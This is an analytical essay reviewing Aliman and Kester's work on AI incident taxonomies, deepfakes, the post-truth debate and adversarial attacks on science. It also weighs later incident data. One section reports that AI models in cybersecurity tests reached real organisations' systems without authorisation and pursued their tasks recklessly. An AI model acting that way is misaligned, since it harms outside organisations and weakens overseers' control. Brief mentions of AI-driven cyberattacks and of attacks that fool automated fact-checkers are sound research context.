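κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on 12 of the 15 clusters would give (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.6. That would be respectable, but three clusters would still be in dispute.

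The authors chose a lethal threshold partly because they expected less disagreement about death than about lesser harms. That is sensible, but it does not help raters with their main task of judging whether a lethal version is plausible.

All five ordinary design-failure clusters drop off the list, including algorithmic bias, which covers inaccurate medical diagnoses and mistaken facial identification. Yet a patient could plausibly die after a missed diagnosis, or armed police could confront the wrong person. Automated peer pressure stays on the list, although it would take several further steps and the help of malicious actors to make it lethal. The two research clusters stay because the authors replace the well-meaning researchers in the real incidents with malicious ones. The final count of six to two therefore reflects what the authors chose to imagine more than the relative danger of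 malice and accident.

They can partly defend this because AI ethics researchers already study ordinary failures, and the paper refers readers to those researchers' guidelines. But a regulator who worked only from the final list would miss harms that are common and serious but not lethal. The scale also doesn't account for likelihood and gives one death the same score as a thousand.

Aliman and colleagues say the method cannot predict future incidents, because a record shows only past patterns, many incidents go unreported, and attackers may invent something that none of the stories describe. They call the record a valuable but incomplete way to prepare. Judging the eight stories as forecasts would be unfair, but comparing them with later events is still useful.

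At least one of the stories has come true. In February 2025 a sixteen-year-old in Kentucky died by suicide after blackmailers sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself, his parents told CBS News. His death closely matches the story about sexual blackmail, although predicting it took limited foresight, since victims of deepfake pornography had already reported suicidal thoughts by 2020. The stories about vehicles, deceived machines and medical AI describe a mechanism that investigators could look for after a death. The stories about disinformation, doubt and peer pressure are much harder to check, because political violence has many causes and the three stories overlap.

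### Has malice proved to be the main problem?

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025 and found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures. It also found that academic work often focuses too much on adversarial attacks. This counts somewhat against the claim that malice is understudied, although such attacks usually belong under Ib rather than Ia.

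In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, lack of capability or robustness is the largest category, at 19.78 per cent of incidents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18.16 per cent, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation another 11.75 per cent. Together, these last two largely malicious categories make up about 30 per cent.

Such figures cannot settle the ranking. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that counts depend on how each database defines and collects incidents, and that people under-report harm from AI. The frequency of incidents is also a poor measure of their severity.

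Recent cyberattacks support Kester and Aliman more strongly. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and cyber operations.

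Even so, the expected surge in attacks took time to arrive. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. In one case, an agent given very little instruction found and exploited a weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina in 90 minutes.

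This rise supports the emphasis on malice but not on inventiveness. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that it also said the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". The changes were in speed, persistence and cost. Defenders can therefore do much to prevent these attacks without guessing what anyone will invent.

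The Argentine case also shows a gap in the 2021 list. The 2021 paper dropped its cluster on AI-assisted crime because its authors found no plausible lethal version, but an attack that shuts down a hospital would be one.

"Malicious design" is also an awkward name for much of this activity. The NCSC described attackers who repurpose software that others built to test defences. Yampolskiy's original taxonomy classes harmful orders to a finished AI as attacks after deployment. *The AI risk repository* (2024) accordingly puts the use of a language model for political fake news in that category, whereas the observatory paper puts AI-made disinformation under Ia. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, avoids the problem by classifying harm by whether it came from the use the provider intended or from misuse. Misuse includes cases where a system works as designed but someone uses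 it to cause harm. That category fits the 2026 evidence better, because most attackers do not need to design an AI.

### Accidents with no place in the taxonomy

Other events in 2026 involved no malicious person. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer.

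The Claude incidents could fit two categories in the taxonomy. Human error in setting up the tests suggests an operational failure, risk Id. Anthropic's first account, in July, called the incidents closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had tended to misread evidence that the systems were real, and they had pursued their tasks recklessly. This behavior suggests a design mistake, risk Ic.

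Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but it also says that a model should behave properly when that isolation fails. The two causes need different repairs, since fixing a network does not make a model less reckless. The timing is also unclear, because the models were being tested but they harmed systems in actual use.

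A column for internal causes would at least record that the models' own behaviour mattered. Yampolskiy's taxonomy had one, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a descendant of that taxonomy, which the AI Incident Tracker, a public database, now uses to sort incidents by entity, intention and timing. Recording the AI as a cause does not excuse the people who trained the models and set up the tests, so the authors' claim about human responsibility stands. But Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, so classing the behaviour as a "design mistake" would assign responsibility here without explaining why the behaviour occurred.

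An observatory could solve the filing problem by recording several causes for each incident. The method's second step would also be useful. If the exposed systems had controlled medical equipment, the same combination of errors could have killed someone, and the incidents would pass the lethal threshold even though no malicious actor was involved.

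## Fake worlds, fake evidence and whether truth is at risk

In their papers on deception, Aliman and Kester extend their concern with malicious design to what people see, hear and read. They start with immersive journalism, which uses virtual reality to place the audience inside a news event. In the 2020 paper on malicious design in AIVR, the combined use of AI and virtual reality, they consider how somebody could use deepfakes to spread disinformation in this medium. An attacker might, for example, take a reconstruction of a real street battle and give one of the soldiers a politician's face and voice. Aliman and Kester use the term "immersive falsehood" for a fake virtual-reality experience built to deceive for malicious ends.

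Much of the worry is about memory. Virtual reality is good at producing durable memories, so a viewer might later recall a false scene as something they had witnessed. The authors propose to develop defences through "immersive design fictions", in which people build and explore imagined attacks in virtual reality before real attackers try them. They expect this to produce tools that people can keep updating, not a complete solution.

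Criminals have already done something similar without headsets. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) describes a January 2024 fraud in Hong Kong in which everyone on a video call except the victim was fake, and the victim lost $25 million. It reports that people detect deepfakes with about 55.5 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing.

### Why the authors deny a post-truth age

In their post-truth paper, also from 2020, Aliman and Kester ask whether immersive falsehoods could worsen the supposed loss of truth. They reject the question because it assumes, wrongly in their view, that the senses used to give people the truth directly.

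They draw on psychological research according to which the brain constructs experience from prior knowledge and signals from the body and the outside world. Feelings make this experience seem like a direct view of the world, an effect called "affective realism". A headset therefore adds an artificial layer to an experience the brain has already constructed. Scientific observation depends on concepts too. Pluto exists whatever anyone thinks of it, but it stopped being a planet when astronomers changed their definition.

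The authors also separate social reality, such as money and language, which exists because people agree on it, from physical reality, which does not depend on agreement. Fakes could profoundly distort social reality, including some democratic processes. But if truth is not consensus and, as Popper argued, observations cannot prove it, then fakes can destroy both consensus and apparent proof without changing what is true.

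This argument is sound, but few worried people make the claim it rebuts. Most fear that the public will lose track of the facts, not that the facts will cease to exist. The point that access to reality was always indirect doesn't help much either. A thermometer measures a patient's temperature only indirectly, and it still matters whether somebody has tampered with it.

Aliman and Kester are more worried that fakes could corrupt the material people use to refute claims. Historians and forensic investigators look for contradictions between sources, and a forger can plant or remove those contradictions. Scientists can often repeat an experiment, but they also rely on other scientists to report results honestly, and an attacker could fabricate an entire confirming experiment. Aliman and Kester expect that fakes would fool many scientists if they became realistic enough.

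Kester and Aliman still deny that this would bring a "post-falsification" age. As Duhem and Quine pointed out, refutation has always depended on background assumptions. Fakes slow refutation by tricking people into wrong assumptions, but Kester and Aliman consider this "a matter of degree, rather than a matter of kind".

### How much a recording still tells the viewer

The philosopher Don Fallis offers a less comforting analysis. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. On his account, a video carries information that an event happened if such a video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how much:

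P(video | event) / P(video | no event)

Deepfakes raise the bottom number. Fallis compares them to harmless snakes with the colouring of venomous ones. The more of these snakes there are, the less a predator can learn from the colouring, even though the venomous snakes have not changed.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, illustrate the loss with a video of a politician committing a crime. Before deepfakes, the chance that the video was true might be 0.9, and afterwards 0.5. How bad this is depends on what the viewer believed beforehand. If the viewer already thought the crime as likely as not, the video used to multiply the odds of the crime by 9 and now leaves them unchanged. If the viewer had put the chance at one in ten, the video used to multiply the odds by 81 and now multiplies them by 9, so it is still useful evidence.

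Aliman and Kester say that this kind of worry belongs to the Bayesian view of science and does not arise for a Popperian. But a Popperian also needs observations to refute a theory. If a video of a black swan is equally likely whether or not black swans exist, it cannot count against the theory that all swans are white. Fallis's analysis therefore applies to refutation as well as to proof.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that the threat is serious. They compare photography to signalling between animals, which still works despite a good deal of cheating. Most people who take and view pictures want accurate ones, cameras work largely automatically, and journalists and scientists punish forgers. Fakes also used to be harder to make than genuine pictures. In 2022, a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skill, time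 and plenty of footage of the target. This difficulty offers less protection now that commercial tools generate video from a written description.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, comes closer to Aliman and Kester's position. He responds to the philosopher Regina Rini, who thinks deepfakes change the kind of knowledge a video gives, since viewers once relied on their own perception and must now trust whoever made the recording. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers always depended on a social practice with rules about making, editing and publishing recordings. People already broke those rules by slowing videos down or showing them out of context, so deepfakes make an existing problem worse. This is a better argument for "a matter of degree" than the one about indirect perception, because it makes clear that the rules and the people who enforce them need protecting.

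### When a difference of degree is decisive

A change of degree can still decide whether error-correction works. Suppose that 100 false claims appear each month and critics can refute all of them, so there is no backlog. If fakes slow the critics to 80 refutations a month, 240 false claims will be left unrefuted after a year, and the number will keep growing.

Aliman and Kester could reply that critics need not refute every claim separately. The law of conservation of energy refutes every video of a perpetual-motion machine at once. This advantage of good explanations makes the backlog less worrying in physics. But no comparable law refutes a fake video of a minister taking a bribe, because ministers do sometimes take bribes.

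Trust can also collapse at a threshold. Atencia-Linares and Artiga note that pollinators will stop visiting a type of flower if fake ones are dangerous enough, even when the fakes are rare. The same reasoning applies to a news editor who cannot tell genuine videos from fake ones. If a fraction p of them are genuine, each genuine one brings a benefit b, and each fake does damage c, publishing is worthwhile only if:

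p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (b + c)

If a fake does nine times as much damage as a genuine video does good, the editor should publish only when more than 90 per cent of videos are genuine. A fall from 91 to 89 per cent would then keep every video out of the news, including the genuine ones.

Harris (2022) adds in *Real Fakes* that the effort of checking can have a similar effect. A reader may be confident that real science can be distinguished from fake science and still decide that doing so would take too much work. Fewer people then use the method of refutation, even though it remains available.

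### Courts and elections

Science, unlike courts and elections, has no deadlines. A mistaken theory can survive for decades and still be replaced by a better one, so someone defending scientific method can treat delay as a setback rather than a defeat.

A court must also judge a single past event that nobody can repeat. It may convict an innocent person by accepting a fake video, or free a guilty one by distrusting a real video. A guilty defendant can exploit this by claiming that a genuine recording is fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". A reliable record of who made the recording and who has handled it since helps a court more than a theory of refutation does. Keeping such records is one of the practices that Habgood-Coote wants people to protect.

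A refutation that arrives a week after an election may be correct but cannot change the result. Aliman and Kester do not claim otherwise, since they count consensus and democratic processes as part of the social reality that fakes can distort. Their denial of a post-truth age therefore defends science but gives voters little reassurance. More honest politics might not help either. *Deepfakes and Democracy* argues that a politics reformed to care more about truth could be the perfect environment for deepfakes to cause disruption. This is plausible because false evidence does the most damage where people act on evidence.

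It is less clear how much deepfakes persuade people. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. They found the evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive inconclusive, partly because many experiments did not compare them with other misinformation, such as a false written story. They also cite two studies in which doctored photographs were no better than text at planting false memories. This somewhat weakens the fear of false memories, although photographs are a poor guide to virtual reality. The review's search ended in April 2024, so it cannot show how newer, more realistic fakes affect people.

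The same review describes research on Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, in which the most common misinformation involving deepfakes was the claim that real material was fake. This finding fits Kester and Aliman's idea of automated disconcertion better than it fits a fear of perfect forgeries.

### Fake evidence in science

In 2021, Aliman and Kester introduced the term "scientific and empirical adversarial" (SEA) AI attacks for AI-generated material deliberately made to mislead science or engineering. At the time, they considered such attacks technically feasible but not yet common. They examined the use of AI-made data to mislead security engineers and of AI-made text to manipulate scientific writing.

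Researchers have since studied attacks of both kinds. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) examine how attackers could use language models against systems that extract information about cyber threats from text. A false alarm could send defenders after a threat that does not exist. *Inconsistent Reasoning Attacks* describes a method that uses language models to reword scientific claims repeatedly until an automatic fact-checker misjudges them. The method succeeded against MultiVerS, a leading checker, more often than other attacks did. An author could also try to sway language models that help to referee papers, using confident wording or planted context.

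These experiments show weaknesses in software that checks science, but they don't show that forgers are already corrupting science on a large scale. The philosopher Krist Vaesen, in *AI, the crisis from without, and a personal confession*, argues that AI makes fraud easier and worsens the unchecked spread of novelty, but does not change the nature of science's existing crisis. Vaesen therefore also treats the change as "a matter of degree", but concludes that it makes reform more urgent.

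Aliman and Kester recommend countering SEA attacks with strategies that are "explanation-anchored, trust-disentangled and adversarial". They present this combination, with caveats, as one possible defence among others.

The explanation-anchored strategy follows from Deutsch's standard for good explanations. Aliman and Kester have since argued that a science built on explanations can stay resilient because nobody can forge the discovery of a better explanation. But people still have to recognise a good explanation, and a recent experiment suggests that many cannot.

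Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 questions each, along with an AI's answer and explanation for each question. Ten of the answers were correct, and the other 30 were wrong but came with explanations in the same style. The participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. When they relied on the explanation, which they did about 65 per cent of the time, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones.

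That comparison makes people look slightly more gullible than they were, because someone who spots an error will probably cite their own knowledge and so drop out of the group that relied on the explanation. Among people who relied on prior knowledge, trust fell from 5.76 for correct answers to 4.47 for wrong ones. Across all answers, the gap was about 0.37 points, so people still trusted wrong answers more than 90% as much as correct ones.

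The results also varied by subject. In mathematics and logic, participants trusted correct answers more than wrong ones (4.98 against 3.95), but in biology and medicine they trusted wrong answers more (5.10 against 4.76). Explanations seem to protect people mainly when they can check the reasoning themselves.

Aliman and Kester can reasonably reply that if the same style of explanation can support both a right and a wrong answer, it is easy to vary, and so is what Deutsch tells people to reject. The participants were also members of the public rather than scientists, and they reported trust without having to act on it. Even so, the reply depends on readers noticing that an explanation is easy to vary. On an unfamiliar medical question, most of them will not know which details could have been different.

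The name **trust-disentangled** suggests judging a claim separately from one's trust in its source. Fan and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that explanations with citations and statistics earned more trust in nearly every subject, whether or not the answer was right. Readers who ignored citations and statistics until they had checked them would be harder to fool.

But nobody can do this for everything. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) describe public claims as resting on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust, which people have incentives to exploit. An engineer who uses a published figure for the strength of steel relies on such a chain and cannot repeat every measurement in it. It is more practical to make each link checkable and have independent people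 check the most important ones.

In the **adversarial** strategy, defenders presumably attack their own evidence before somebody else does, as red teams do with software. A journal could commission fake papers and see how many its referees accept. This is the easiest of the three strategies to evaluate, because it produces a count of failures.

### Remedies in virtual reality

Some fakes will get past legal and technical barriers, so the post-truth paper also proposes ways to help people who have already experienced a fake. Neither that paper nor the later paper on misdirection reports testing its proposals with users.

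One idea is to measure a viewer's bodily arousal during virtual-reality news and display it as a prompt to think critically. A strong reaction is a poor sign of falsehood, since genuine footage of a massacre should also upset people. The display could also miss deceptions delivered calmly. Fan and colleagues found that misleading explanations were most persuasive when they had the neutral tone of an expert.

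Counterfactual training is more promising. Trainees would experience a mixture of real news and plausible fakes and practise questioning both. Other virtual scenes would show them what false memories and deepfake-induced doubt can lead to, and might remind them of their own mortality, which can encourage safer behaviour. The training resembles "pre-bunking", in which people receive a warning and accurate information before they encounter misinformation. Any trial would need to measure how often trainees reject real recordings as well as how often they catch fakes, because someone who learned to doubt everything would catch every fake but be highly vulnerable to automated disconcertion.

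Aliman and Kester also want social media to reward criticism and lifelong learning, with bots steering attention towards both. They describe this as turning confirmation bias against itself. But the observatory paper lists automated peer pressure as a danger, and here they propose something very similar as a remedy. People who question claims because bots reward questioning have not necessarily become independent thinkers, and whoever controls the bots could change what gets rewarded.

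Two years later, Aliman and Kester (2022), in *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security*, developed the idea of using virtual reality to train against such threats. They also proposed using AI to help defenders imagine attacks, with deepfake text as an example.

### A game that AI is supposed to lose

The most elaborate proposal is in *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness in AIVR* (2023), an unpublished paper that borrows from the psychology of stage magic. Magicians misdirect an audience's perception, memory or reasoning. They may use a joke to draw people's eyes away from a hand, or retell a trick so that people misremember it. Aliman and Kester propose a two-level virtual reality game in which AI characters would use such methods on players, so that players learn to recognise the methods.

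The imitation level is a modern version of Alan Turing's imitation game. In Turing's original, a judge questions a man and a woman without seeing them and tries to identify the woman. A machine then takes the man's place. The authors expect AI to be able to make itself indistinguishable from a person at this level.

The transformation level has two virtual rooms. In one, a human scientist works live with two AI assistants. In the other, an AI takes the scientist's place, perhaps one trained on that scientist's past work. The judge must identify the room with the human. To stand out, the scientist should make a "creative leap", an idea that seems impossible or useless by current standards but leads to a better explanation. The authors believe that present-day AI can imitate anything imitable, but that such leaps can't be imitated.

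Even if that is true, the judge has to recognise the leap immediately. This looks very hard in the authors' own example, the claim that Leonardo da Vinci described ideas that were impossible in his time and became real up to four centuries later. A judge in 1500 could not easily have distinguished those ideas from fantasy, and an AI can produce fantasies endlessly. Most scientists could not make such a leap on demand either. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 also make the premise less secure than it was in 2023, although a defender could say that they extended existing theories rather than replacing them.

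Aliman and Kester add that success depends on how willing and resolute the players are. This makes the premise hard to refute, because they could blame any failure on a player's lack of resolve. A fair trial would fix the rules in advance and include only scientists who agreed beforehand that they were ready. A judge who was guessing would have only about a 2 per cent chance of picking the right room at least 15 times out of 20, so a result that good would be evidence that something distinguishes the human. If many judges did no better than chance with many scientists, Aliman and Kester would have a good reason to give up the premise. The training might still be useful, since players could learn how misdirection works without ever finding the scientist.
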